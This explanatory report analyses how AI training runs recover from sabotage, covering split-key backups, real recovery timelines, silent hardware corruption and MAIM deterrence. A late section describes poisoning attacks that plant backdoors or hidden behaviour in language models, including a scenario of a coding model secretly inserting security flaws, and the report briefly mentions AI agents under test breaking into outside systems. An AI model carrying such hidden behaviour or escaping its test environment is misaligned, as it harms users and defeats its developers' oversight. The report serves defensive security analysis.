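A key that any three of five custodians can rebuild protects better against both theft and sabotage than a single key with one holder. Requiring more shares reduces the risk of theft but increases the risk of sabotage, so an owner mainly worried about theft would require four shares, and one mainly worried about sabotage would require two. Giving each copy its own key produces almost the same result as requiring two of five shares and needs no special mathematics.

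Owners can also split the files themselves. Baker and colleagues mention OceanStore, a research system that stores many partial copies and can rebuild the data from a subset of them. If any three of five pieces were enough to rebuild a file, each piece could be a third of the size of the original. Five pieces of a 4.9 TB checkpoint would take up about 8.2 TB, compared with 24.5 TB for five complete copies. But a stolen piece might contain readable weights, and RAND warns that even a quarter of some models' weights could be dangerous in the wrong hands. The owner would therefore have to encrypt the pieces too, and would again need to protect a key.

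Split keys protect archives much better than they protect machines in use. A training cluster has to read its weights at every step, so the key or the decrypted weights must always be there. A thief would probably go after those machines instead of collecting shares. For an archive that the owner opens only after a disaster, gathering three custodians is a small inconvenience. But the custodians must be separate in practice. If all five keep their shares behind the same company login system, an intruder who controls that system could obtain or destroy every share at once.

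## How long did organisations take to recover from wiped systems and lost backups?

The delay formula includes a restore time, *R*. It can't be estimated from records of ordinary crashes, because an intrusion leaves the owner unsure which machines, accounts and files to trust. The best evidence comes from organisations outside AI that had to rebuild after an attack, an accidental deletion or a fire.

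| Case | Cause | What the organisation lost | What survived | First main services back | Recovery complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk, 2017 | Attack | 49,000 laptops, about 3,500 of 6,200 servers | Stored data, backups and one copy of the login directory | 9 days | About 3 months |
| ARCHER supercomputer, 2020 | Break-in | No data, as far as reported | All data | 10 days | 10 days |
| Balena cluster, 2020 | Break-in | No data, as far as reported | All data | 9 days | 9 days |
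| CSCS supercomputers, 2020 | Break-in | No data, as far as reported | All data | 13 days at most | Not stated |
| SuperMUC-NG supercomputer, 2020 | Break-in | No data, as far as reported | All data | More than 2 weeks | Not stated |
| UniSuper, 2024 | Accident | A private cloud with hundreds of virtual machines | Backups in another Google service and with another provider | 7 days | 14 days |
| South Korean government, 2025 | Accident (fire) | 96 systems destroyed, more than 600 others stopped | Backups for 95 of the 96 | 3 days | 95 days |

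The times run from the attack, the closure, the fire or the first public notice.

### Maersk kept its data but lost the machines

In 2017, malware called NotPetya spread through companies that did business with Ukraine, including the Danish shipping group Maersk. Adam Banks, then Maersk's technology chief, put the damage at 49,000 laptops, about 3,500 of 6,200 servers and about 1,000 of 1,200 applications (Computer Weekly, *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief*, 2019).

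Banks recalled in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025) that the malware did not infect Maersk's Linux machines, mainframes or storage network, so the company still had its backups. But the index listing what each backup held was on an infected server.

The login system was a bigger problem. A Windows network depends on servers called domain controllers, which hold the list of accounts and permissions. Maersk had about 150, and each copied its data to the others so that any one could replace the rest. Bekker (2018) points out that this plan did not allow for losing them all at once. One server, in Lagos according to Banks and in Ghana according to Bekker, survived because a power cut had taken it offline. An employee removed its drive, and Maersk sent the company jet to collect him and the drive. Banks thinks this copy shortened the recovery by as much as four weeks.

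The loss of all but one of Maersk's 150 controllers is an example of common-cause loss. The controllers shared a network and a set of administrator rights, and one survived only by luck. If the malware had instead had an independent 90% chance of reaching each one, the chance of losing all 150 would have been about one in seven million. Banks guesses that the malware would have hit 400 to 500 machines instead of 55,000 if nobody had held permanent administrator rights.

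Estimates of Maersk's recovery time differ because they use different end points. Maersk's chairman said the company reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. According to Banks in Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC* (2019), staff rebuilt the login directory and the first 2,000 laptops between days four and nine, restored all global applications within two weeks, and finished the laptops within four. Deloitte, a consultancy that helped with the recovery, gives five weeks for the core systems in its *UK Impact Report*. In 2025 Banks said that the business was fully back after three months. The chairman's ten days can't include every PC if the laptops took four weeks, so Banks's stages are a better guide.

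Maersk also had help that an AI developer might not get. About 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM joined its own 2,000 technology staff, and Banks credits the company's openness about the attack. A developer that restricts access to its weights to a few dozen people could hardly admit thousands of outsiders within a week. But Maersk's laptops were in offices around the world, and no shop had enough USB sticks to send them all the new software. A training cluster's machines are close together on a fast network and run nearly identical software, so reinstalling them should be much quicker.

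### Supercomputers that closed after break-ins

In the spring of 2020, intruders broke into research supercomputers across Europe. These machines resemble a training cluster more than Maersk's offices do, because they run long jobs on thousands of linked processors. Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* cites a German journalist who counted at least nine attacked machines in Germany, six of them offline at the time. bwHPC's notice to users, *IT security incident*, lists five closed systems and gives no reopening date.

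The operators described here reported no destroyed research data, so their closures show how long it takes to restore trust when there is nothing to recompute.

ARCHER, then Britain's national research supercomputer, closed on 11 May and reopened on 21 May. In those ten days, according to *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020), its operators reset all users' passwords and login keys and changed the administrators' credentials. They also returned the machine's own file systems to their state before the break-in, scanned the attached storage for compromised files, and added protection and monitoring.

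The University of Bath's cluster, Balena, had about 3,000 processor cores to ARCHER's 118,080, but it stayed closed for almost as long, from 13 to 22 May. *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) is an hour-by-hour account of the response by the incident commander. On 19 May he told a senior colleague that Balena would stay offline because the team did not know how the intruders had gained control and could not be sure it had fixed the flaw. Meanwhile, a staff member was trying to rebuild the cluster on a newer version of its operating system. He had trouble with a file system from a different supplier, and the company that had assembled the cluster had gone out of business. On 20 May the team decided to reopen with the old version, updated, although it still did not know what the intruders had exploited.

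The Swiss centre CSCS shut down on 14 May and restored user access by 27 May (CSCS, 2020). The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) in Munich took longer. It cut off outside access in mid-May, and users still could not log in on 1 June, according to LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020). LRZ's director, Dieter Kranzlmüller, hoped to reopen within days, but only from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., so that staff could monitor the machines more closely. Normal operation would have to wait until staff had reinstalled the machines.

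ARCHER had about 40 times as many cores as Balena, but its closure lasted only a day longer. Four closures are too few to establish how restore time grows with size, especially as some of the centres exchanged information. But they suggest that investigating took longer than reinstalling machines. If so, a very large training cluster need not take proportionally longer to recover than a small one.

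A supercomputer can also keep computing while it is closed to users. Kranzlmüller told users that LRZ's machines were still running, although nobody could fetch the results. ARCHER's operators also let running and queued jobs continue, according to SecurityWeek's *Access to UK Supercomputer Suspended Following Cyberattack* (2020). ARCHER's utilisation was 80% in May, compared with 83% in April, so it may have lost little computing time, unless the operators left the closed days out of the calculation.

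An AI developer could likewise let a training run continue while investigators worked. It could keep the new progress only if the investigators later concluded that the intruders had not interfered with the run, but in that case it would lose almost no training time. A developer that suspected a hostile state would probably stop the run.

### An accidental deletion that removed both duplicates

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, lost its main computer systems in 2024 through an accident at Google. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the loss to early 2023, when Google's staff set up a private cloud for the fund and left one field blank. The system gave the cloud a one-year term by default and deleted it when the term ended. The fund got no warning because Google warns customers only about deletions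 they have requested.

The fund had duplicated its systems in two places, and the deletion removed both. UniSuper and Google described these as two geographies in a joint statement (UniSuper, 2024). Google later specified that the private cloud spanned two zones, or separate groups of facilities, within one region. Backups in Google's ordinary storage service in that same region survived, as did those UniSuper kept with another provider.

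Separate control therefore protected the fund more than distance did. A duplicate in another zone was deleted because it belonged to the same private cloud, while a backup in the same region survived because it belonged to a different service. A training project that keeps two synchronised copies under one cloud subscription may lose both in a single deletion, even if the copies are far apart. A waiting period on deletion has to cover the provider's automatic processes as well as the customer's commands.

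UniSuper's recovery took two weeks even with good backups. The dated notices in its *Outage update* (2024) begin on 2 May. Members could log in again on 9 May, most online services returned by 13 May, and the last ones returned on 15 May. Before members could use the restored data, teams from both companies worked around the clock to recreate the private cloud, its network and security settings, and hundreds of virtual machines. The fund reported in *What we have learned from our systems outage* (2025) that it lost no member data. An attack that did the same damage would probably have taken longer to repair, because the teams would also have had to search for an intruder.

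### A fire that destroyed the only copy of a large store

On 26 September 2025, a fire broke out in a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries. This was also an accident. According to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*, the fire destroyed 96 systems, and staff shut down 551 more to protect them from the heat. Officials later raised the number of affected systems from 647 to 709.

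Of the 96 destroyed systems, 95 had backups. The exception was G-Drive, and the government lost all 858 TB of officials' working files stored there. In The Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*, a ministry official calls G-Drive "large-capacity, low-performance storage".

That description would also fit the slower disks where a training project keeps its old checkpoints. G-Drive's 858 TB would hold about 175 full checkpoints of Llama 3.1 405B. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could have copied all of it to another site in about eight days, so size alone doesn't explain why it had no backup.

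The other 95 systems still had their data but did not return quickly. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports that none of the 96 had a standby set of machines ready to take over. The government had 46 services running by 29 September, according to Free Malaysia Today's *South Korea restores some services after data centre fire* (2025). By 9 October it had restored 27% of the 709 affected systems, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*. More than 400 systems that the fire had not destroyed were therefore still off after 13 days. In the first week, crews were removing dust, a job that officials had first expected to take two weeks.

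The Asia Business Daily reported that 89% of the systems, including all 40 in the top-priority group, were working by 31 October, 35 days after the fire. On 30 December, after 95 days, the government announced that it had restored all 709, according to the newspaper's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. These systems served hundreds of different purposes, so 95 days is a poor forecast for a cluster that does one job. The 35 days for the top-priority group is a better forecast, but that recovery also involved many kinds of software and a burned building.

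### Why restoring can take longer than repeating the lost work

Suppose an attacker wipes a training cluster when the newest clean copy of the weights is 12 hours old, and the owner needs ten days to reopen the cluster, as ARCHER's operators did. The run would be back where it was after ten and a half days, and repeating the lost training would account for less than 5% of the delay. With weekly copies, repeating the lost training would take three and a half days on average, still only about a third of the time the cluster was closed.

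Searching for an intruder can be slow, and the findings can change. On the evening of 12 May 2020, Bath's system administrator saw no sign that the intruders had gained full control of Balena, but by the next afternoon he believed they had. ARCHER's operators learned of their intruder because its manufacturer, Cray, recognised traces that another site had warned it about. Davenport complains that British centres shared too little information with one another. Rival AI companies might share even less about intrusions.

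A police investigation can delay recovery. LRZ consulted the investigating authorities before deciding when to reopen, and five of its staff were supporting the investigation.

During or after the search, staff have to rebuild the machines from software that the intruder could not have changed. Maersk spent part of the first three days designing a new, stronger version of its Windows setup. Microsoft had broken the malware's encryption, but staff would have had to unlock each computer separately. Banks estimates that rebuilding the computers instead saved 8 to 10 days.

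On a training cluster, the copying should be quick, since it took only minutes in the FFTrainer tests. It is harder to confirm that the installation files and the servers that distribute them are clean. If they are not, reinstalling puts the intruder's changes back on every machine.

Replacing credentials takes time because people have to take part. ARCHER's operators required every user to set a new password and upload a new login key, and self-service account requests rose from 226 in April to 2,476 in May. Another 1,633 followed in June, after the machine had reopened. Bath's team reset only the accounts of people who had used Balena while it was under attack, instead of all 25,000 university accounts. A training cluster has fewer users, but it also has accounts that belong to programs, such as the one that writes checkpoints to remote storage, and failing to reset one of those could let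 the intruder back in.

The owner also has to check the saved copies before using them. ARCHER's operators scanned the attached storage for compromised files. Such a scan can find planted programs, but it can't detect changes to the numbers in a checkpoint. The newest copy may also have been saved after the intrusion began. Kranzlmüller dated the first of the 2020 break-ins to the beginning of the year, about four months before the centres closed.

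Some of these jobs can overlap, and the owner decides how thorough to be with each. Bath reopened Balena without knowing which flaw had given the intruders full control. A developer in a close race could do the same and perhaps resume training within days, at the risk that the attacker would return. A developer that insisted on a complete explanation first might wait indefinitely. Davenport writes that, six years later, the wider community still doesn't know what the attackers exploited.

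For an AI developer whose hardware and backups are intact, one to three weeks seems a reasonable guess for restoring its systems. The supercomputer centres took between nine days and a little over two weeks, UniSuper took two weeks, and Maersk restored its global applications in two weeks. A state that prepared the attack carefully and tried to stay hidden could make recovery take longer.

Preparation could shorten recovery. Banks admits that Maersk had no plan for losing all its technology at once, and Bath had no security plan for its cluster. A second cluster with separate administrators would help most, since the owner could load a clean copy there while investigators examined the first. Bath took a small step in this direction by giving its next machine two sets of control computers, so one can keep working while staff update the other.

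### Stopping as a precaution

An AI cluster can be out of use for days even when no intruder has damaged it. LRZ closed its AI cluster twice in May 2026 because published security flaws might affect it. One closure lasted 16 hours (LRZ, *AI Systems Resume Operations*, 2026) and the other lasted 98 (LRZ, *Unscheduled Maintenance, 19 May 2026*, 2026). Both times, LRZ ended all running jobs and left users to reschedule them. LRZ found no sign in its logs that anyone had used the known attack methods. The longer closure would have taken up 4.5% of a 90-day training run.

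OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their training in 2026 after AI agents under test broke into outside systems. OpenAI paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Neither company reported losing any saved training state, so checkpoints could not have shortened either pause. The pauses were voluntary precautions and covered only part of each company's training, so they don't indicate how long a wiped cluster takes to rebuild.

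A saboteur might exploit the same caution. Convincing evidence of a break-in could stop a careful developer for a week or more, even if the intruder never found a checkpoint. This would be easier if the developer had announced that it would stop at the first sign of intrusion. Later attempts would probably cause shorter delays, because staff would learn which checks they needed and prepare clean machines in advance.

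### Damage that copies can't repair

Copies can restore files, but not a burned server or a broken power supply. Small equipment faults don't take long to repair. Circuit breakers at ARCHER's site tripped by mistake three times in June 2020, and the machine was down for 33, 6 and 48 hours. That is about three and a half days in total, compared with ten days for the break-in a month earlier.

Large-scale damage is different because the delay depends on how soon the owner can get other machines. Gladstone AI, an American company that advises on AI security, claimed in 2025 that an attack could put a data centre out of use for six to twelve months. That would be two to four times as long as Maersk's recovery, the longest of these recoveries from a digital attack. Broken equipment would explain such a delay better than wiped files would. Gladstone published the claim with redactions, and without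 the missing details, the claim can't be used to estimate how long restoring systems would take after a purely digital attack.

Wildeford and Delaney suggest moving work to another site when equipment is destroyed, but South Korea's experience shows that this can take months without preparation. Three days after the fire, officials expected to need at least two weeks to rebuild the 96 destroyed systems at a government centre in Daegu, according to MLex's *South Korea scrambles to restore core government systems after data-center fire* (2025). The last three systems to return, which officials had moved to Daegu, came back on 29 December, more than three months after the fire.

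## What if the attack corrupts the training instead of erasing it?

When an attacker deletes checkpoints or wipes machines, the owner usually knows within minutes, and the surviving copies are still good. If the attacker instead tampers with a run and lets it continue, the engineers see nothing wrong, and every later checkpoint contains the effects.

When the engineers find the problem and stop the run, the age of the newest clean copy is the detection delay plus up to one checkpoint interval. With *d* for the detection delay and *t* for the interval, the term *A* in the delay formula averages

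A = d + t/2

Suppose a 90-day run saves a checkpoint every hour, an intruder starts tampering on day 40, and the engineers discover it on day 61. They lose three weeks of training plus at most an hour. Saving every four minutes would only have reduced that extra hour to at most four minutes. Frequent saving limits the damage from a deletion because it keeps *t* small, but here nearly all of the loss comes from *d*, the three weeks before the engineers discovered the tampering.

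Even the three-week figure holds only if somebody kept a checkpoint that old. The table compares four rules for keeping checkpoints in this example, using Epoch AI's estimate of 4,860 GB for a full checkpoint of Llama 3.1 405B.

| What the owner keeps | Storage in use on day 61 | Newest clean copy | Training to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hourly checkpoint | 7.1 PB | Day 40 | 21 days |
| One a day for the last 30 days | 146 TB | Day 39 or 40 | 21 to 22 days |
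| One a week from the start | 39 TB | Day 35 | 26 days |
| Every hourly checkpoint from the last 7 days | 816 TB | None | 61 days |

If corruption goes unnoticed for more than a week, a week of hourly checkpoints leaves the owner no clean copy to restore, even though it takes up more than five times as much storage as a month of daily ones.

The owner also has to work out when the tampering began. If investigators can show only that the intruder had access from day 20, a cautious owner would go back to day 20 and repeat 41 days of training. An intruder who stayed unnoticed for four months, as in the earliest of the 2020 supercomputer break-ins, could have been present throughout a 90-day run.

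### What rolling back cures

Rolling back means loading an older checkpoint and training on from there. Whether it undoes the harm depends on what the attacker did.

| What the attacker does | Does rolling back cure it? | What else the owner has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Slows or crashes jobs | No, because the saved weights are sound and there is nothing to undo | Find and remove the cause |
| Degrades the model through altered files, software or machines | Yes, if a clean copy survives | Remove the cause before restarting |
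| Plants hidden behaviour through altered files, software or machines | Yes, if somebody discovers the behaviour and can date it | Remove the cause before restarting |
| Does either of these through poisoned training data | Only until the run reads the same data again | Find and remove the poisoned data |

Slowing a job wastes much less time per day than corrupting it. If an intruder made every step take 10% longer for three weeks, the run would fall 1.9 days behind, while three weeks of corrupted training could waste all 21 days. The slowdown might also go unnoticed for longer, because large clusters often slow down without any attack. According to *GUARD*, a paper on slow machines in large clusters, the usual health checks test whether hardware works correctly and often miss hardware that has become slow. *Holmes*, using measurements from tens of thousands of GPUs, found that some training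 steps took more than twice the normal time, and that these steps lengthened training more than outright failures did.

Banerjee and Aarne do not analyze attacks of this kind, but they think it quite plausible that states would introduce bugs or inefficiencies into each other's training systems during an intense arms race between the United States and China.

### How often faulty chips corrupt training

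The best evidence on how quickly engineers notice a corrupted run comes from accidents. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result without raising an error, and the training software uses it.

Meta traced six stops during Llama training to such faults, and ByteDance has published a larger record. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Aegis, software that checks calculations while training runs. Over 35 million GPU-hours, Aegis found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a run on 16,384 GPUs would have an incident about every five days. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, such as a loss that was no longer a number. Meta's six stops may therefore understate how often chips corrupted its run, because they include only faults that stopped the job.

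Testing the hardware beforehand misses many faults. The manufacturer's diagnostic tests caught only two of eight GPUs that had already corrupted training jobs. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs in ByteDance's clusters. Tests before the GPUs went into service found only a quarter of the faults, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. The faults are also intermittent. When ByteDance's engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster, the loss jumped in six of them, at different steps each time.

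Zheng and colleagues estimate how many checkpoints a fault spoils before anyone sees it in the loss. A fault that causes a visible change about once in 100 steps spoils about one checkpoint, and one that does so once in 10,000 steps spoils ten or more. As faults get rarer, the computing needed to find the faulty chip by rerunning the job rises much faster than the number of spoiled checkpoints. For the rarest faults in their table, it would take 2.9 times as much computing as the whole training run.

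### Would the damage show in the loss?

Developers have good reason to expect to notice interference. They record the loss at every step and test checkpoints on benchmarks, and they can go back to the last good state, as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues. Banerjee and Aarne add that crude changes to the weights are easy to spot. Random noise makes the loss jump compared with the values logged for earlier checkpoints, and weights set to zero are visible in the file. Because an attacker might also replace the whole model with one trained elsewhere, Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers sign each checkpoint and verify the signature at every later stage.

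Smaller errors can fail to show up in the loss curve at all. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 servers that a cloud company had withdrawn because their chips corrupted data. They trained the same model on each faulty server and on a healthy one, with every other source of variation removed. The loss curves were nearly identical, but the weights drifted steadily apart. On one server the weights matched exactly until step 450 and then diverged. Ma and colleagues conclude that faults may have affected training for an unknown period before a loss spike appears.

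The same experiments suggest that much of this hidden corruption is harmless. When Ma and colleagues trained an existing 7-billion-parameter model further on question-answering tasks, most of the faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than the healthy server's own results did when it read the data in another order. On one server, however, a loss spike near the end of training left a model that scored zero on a test where the healthy server's model scored 91%. The model recovered from spikes earlier in training.

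An owner who found random errors of this kind might reasonably test the newest checkpoint and keep it, without losing any progress. Deliberate tampering is more worrying because an attacker can choose changes that matter and watch the same loss curve as the engineers.

Controlled experiments show that the size of the first jump in the loss is a poor guide to lasting harm. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted the calculations in two small models of 124 and 135 million parameters, altering 100,000 values in one layer at 1% of the training steps. Most of the largest jumps faded as training continued. Faults in one part of the calculation barely moved the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. These models are thousands of times smaller than a frontier model and the corruption was heavy, so the experiment shows that such damage is possible but not how common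 it would be in a large run.

Finding the cause of a corrupted run can also take days after the alert. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance run on about a thousand GPUs in which an alert went off after more than 3,000 steps. Expert engineers investigated for five days without success. The cause was a rare timing bug that had altered a few numbers on one GPU. At the first affected step, the loss differed from a correct run's by only about 0.00001.

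### What automatic checks can catch

The simplest automatic check is to do a calculation twice. Aegis saves time by using calculations that training already repeats. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recomputes them later, so Aegis compares a short fingerprint of each version. For some other calculations it uses checksums, and it reruns anything suspicious when the GPUs would otherwise be idle. Once it confirms an error, engineers can remove the GPU responsible and roll back to the previous checkpoint.

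In production this slowed training by 0.86%, or about 19 hours over a 90-day run. The checks would save as much time as they take if they prevented one three-week loss in 27 such runs. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes software that redoes even less training. It looks for suspicious updates to the weights and recomputes only the latest step, which was enough to limit the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

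These methods catch machines that calculate wrongly. They will miss an intruder's changes to the training program, because the machines will run the changed program correctly and their results will match. Zhou and colleagues' OpGuard could help, because it compares a run with a reference run, which may use older software or even a different training framework, and finds the first operation where the results differ by even a single bit. A team that kept a trusted old version of its program could use this comparison to look for unauthorised changes. But it would have to tell them apart from its own updates, and an intruder might have changed the old version too.

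Exact replay could also help to date the tampering. Engineers could load each daily checkpoint on trusted machines, repeat the following day's steps and compare the result with the next checkpoint. The first mismatch would show when something went wrong. Checking three weeks of training would take as much computing as the original training, but the days could be checked in parallel. The software has to produce identical results from identical inputs. Zheng and colleagues found that this made no measurable difference to speed in ByteDance's runs.

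None of these comparisons would reveal poisoned data, because the original run and the replay would both read the same text.

### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, posts spread on Chinese social media about a trainee who had supposedly sabotaged ByteDance's AI training. According to Fortune (2024), the posts described harmful code and altered settings on a GPU cluster, with damage of up to $10 million. Some alleged that the trainee had attended meetings about the problem while pretending to know nothing.

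ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed the intern in August for "maliciously interfering", according to Chen, a reporter for the South China Morning Post. The company rejected rumours that it had lost millions of dollars and thousands of GPUs, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*.

In November ByteDance sued the former intern in Beijing's Haidian District People's Court, seeking 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, TechNode (2024) reported. ByteDance alleges that he tampered with a project's code in June and July because he was unhappy about how the company shared out resources. It says this disrupted one research project in its commercialisation technology team but no official projects or other business. Suing an intern for this much is unusual in China, according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks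 US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024). The court accepted the case, but its outcome remains unclear, so these details are still ByteDance's allegations.

ByteDance's $1.1 million claim is about a ninth of the figure in the posts. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would pay for 550,000 GPU-hours, or about 1,000 GPUs for 23 days. This is only a rough estimate of the lost training, since the claim may include staff time and other costs, and ByteDance's own computing may cost less.

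According to ByteDance, the interference lasted up to two months. Engineers may have noticed a problem sooner, because tracing a problem to a person can take much longer. Remote and offline copies would have protected the project's earlier checkpoints, but an insider with ordinary access could have spoiled each new training attempt until the company found him.

### Poisoned data and hidden behaviour

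An attacker can also corrupt a model without touching the developer's computers, by planting text where the developer collects training data. Banerjee and Aarne describe how, in 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used to train its R1 model. Users could then bypass the model's safety rules.

Banerjee and Aarne call the planting of hidden behaviour "model subversion" and expect it to take several forms. A steady political bias is the easiest to find, because evaluators can ask the model many political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, which the developer's tests may never include. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about a future model that secretly works for the attacker in many situations without any trigger, though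 they think current models aren't capable of this.

Planting a backdoor may take very little text. Banerjee and Aarne cite a study involving Anthropic researchers, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, in which 250 malicious documents were enough for models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, so an attacker did not need more text for a bigger model. If each document were 1,000 tokens long, 250 of them would make up about one token in 62 million of Llama 3.1's training data. Applying the result to Llama 3.1 405B is an extrapolation, because it has about 30 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study. Another study they cite, covering 24 leading models, found that larger models learned malicious behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data more quickly than smaller ones.

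An outside attacker has little control over the result, because the developer's filters may remove the poisoned documents or the model may not learn the intended behaviour. Someone with access to the post-training data has more precise control, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check this data less carefully than text from the public internet. Filtering may also fail. In one experiment they cite, a language model given an exact description of the attack still could not pick out the poisoned examples.

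Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint doesn't remove poisoned documents from the training data, so an exact restart reads them again. If an attacker's 250 documents were scattered at random through a 90-day run, the model would read the first of them after about nine hours on average, and hardly any checkpoint would come from before that. A model that had seen only a few of the documents might not have learned the behaviour the attacker wanted, but the owner would have to test for it, possibly without knowing what triggers it.

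The owner therefore has to find the poisoned documents before repeating the training. Banerjee and Aarne note that it is hard to trace even a visible bias back to particular examples when a model was trained on trillions of tokens. Records of where each document came from would help, since the owner could drop everything from a suspect source. Further training can suppress an obvious bias, but subtler patterns often remain.

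The delay depends on which stage the attacker poisoned. If only the post-training data is bad, the owner can return to the finished base model and lose a few weeks. If the pre-training data is bad and nobody notices until the run is over, the owner may have to repeat the whole run. In that case spare copies would save no time, and the owner would lose 90 days, the same as if the attacker had destroyed every copy on the last day.

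A rival who only wanted to delay a project would gain nothing from a hidden behaviour until somebody found it. Banerjee and Aarne are more concerned with attackers who want the model to go into service. In their fictional scenario, set in 2028, a company's coding model is in public use for about nine months before the company discovers that it has been adding security flaws to customers' software. The company could retrain the model, but its customers would also have to replace the code the model had written.

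## Would the lost time change a race between rival AI projects?

An attack changes who wins a race only if it delays the leader by more than its lead. Deleting checkpoints delays a prepared owner by a few weeks at most, nearly all of it spent rebuilding systems. The case for sabotage as a tool of statecraft depends on it achieving much more than that.

### What MAIM counts on

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, and argue that a state which built it alone could dominate every other state, so its rivals would act to stop it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the argument by the think tank IAPS, summarises their forecast that states will launch cyberattacks on foreign AI data centres,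 or even physical strikes on the computing and energy supplies that training needs.

The attacks form an escalation ladder. A state would begin with covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, and go on to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with a mild attack gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether it is enough.

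Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe sabotage as relatively easy and say that a state seeking an AI monopoly must assume its competitors will disable the project before it nears completion. Their claim is about stopping projects, so a delay of a few weeks would not be enough to support it.

### Delay or denial

MIRI, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, evaluates MAIM using the theory of deterrence. Deterrence means convincing a state either that its project will fail (denial) or that the consequences of success, such as sanctions, would outweigh the benefits (punishment). MAIM relies mainly on denial, and MIRI doubts that sabotage can achieve it, since developers can resume training from the last good checkpoint.

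MIRI finds the same weakness in attacks on equipment. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. AI chips are spread across several companies and come in different designs, and an owner who noticed an attack could turn off the power. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. The attacks slowed both sides but never halted development. MIRI concedes that the sample is small. The exercises are also weak evidence because the organisers have to decide in advance how much damage each attack does.

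Wildeford and Delaney add that the threat is less believable because an attacker can't be confident of success, and that the victim might retaliate severely. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A state might accept that risk to stop a rival permanently, but probably not to gain two weeks. The American position on attacks against AI is less clear. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the lack of a strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of AI systems as a significant gap, and recommends committing in advance to responses such as sanctions.

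Another sceptic, writing in an online discussion of MAIM, estimated that cyberattacks can't reliably disable anything for more than days to weeks, and noted that there are dozens of large data-centre campuses run by several vendors. The sceptic gave no calculation, but the estimate fits the one to three weeks that supercomputer centres and companies took to recover after losing their systems. It is too low for hidden tampering, or for an attacker who reaches every copy of the weights late in a training run.

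### Which weaknesses spare copies fix

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that frontier projects are vulnerable in several ways. Most companies have lax security. Their data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. The supply chains for the best AI chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. They argue that fixing all this would take so much time and effort that a company would fall behind its competitors.

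Spare copies help with only part of that list.

| Weakness | What an attacker could do | What spare copies change |
|---|---|---|
| Lax security | Delete checkpoints | They limit the lost training to hours or days |
| Lax security | Corrupt training unnoticed | They help only if one predates the tampering |
| Lax security | Steal the weights | Nothing, and each copy is one more target |
| Exposed data centres | Destroy chips, power or cooling | They save the work but not the machines needed to continue it |
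| Fragile supply chain | Block deliveries of new chips | Nothing |

Storing one checkpoint a day costs little compared with the training run, whereas moving a data centre underground would be slow and expensive. A company can protect its saved work against deletion without losing ground to its competitors, so poorly protected checkpoints are the weakness a saboteur should least expect to last.

Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM doesn't have to stop a project permanently. They want it to delay destabilising projects for some years, until states can agree on ways to verify what the others are building. Even if a rival raced ahead, mild attacks would warn it that worse would follow, and it would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it refused to negotiate and fortified its data centres instead, other states would know its intentions.

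Checkpoints matter little if an attack is meant as a warning, because closing a cluster for two weeks sends the same message whether or not the files survive. But a warning works only if the attacker threatens something worse, and MIRI doubts that delay alone would deter a state that believed world dominance was at stake. The threat would then have to include punishment, with a much greater risk of war. MIRI accepts that cautious leaders might give up a project if they thought sabotage was very likely to ruin it. Reliable backups give them less reason to fear this from digital attacks.

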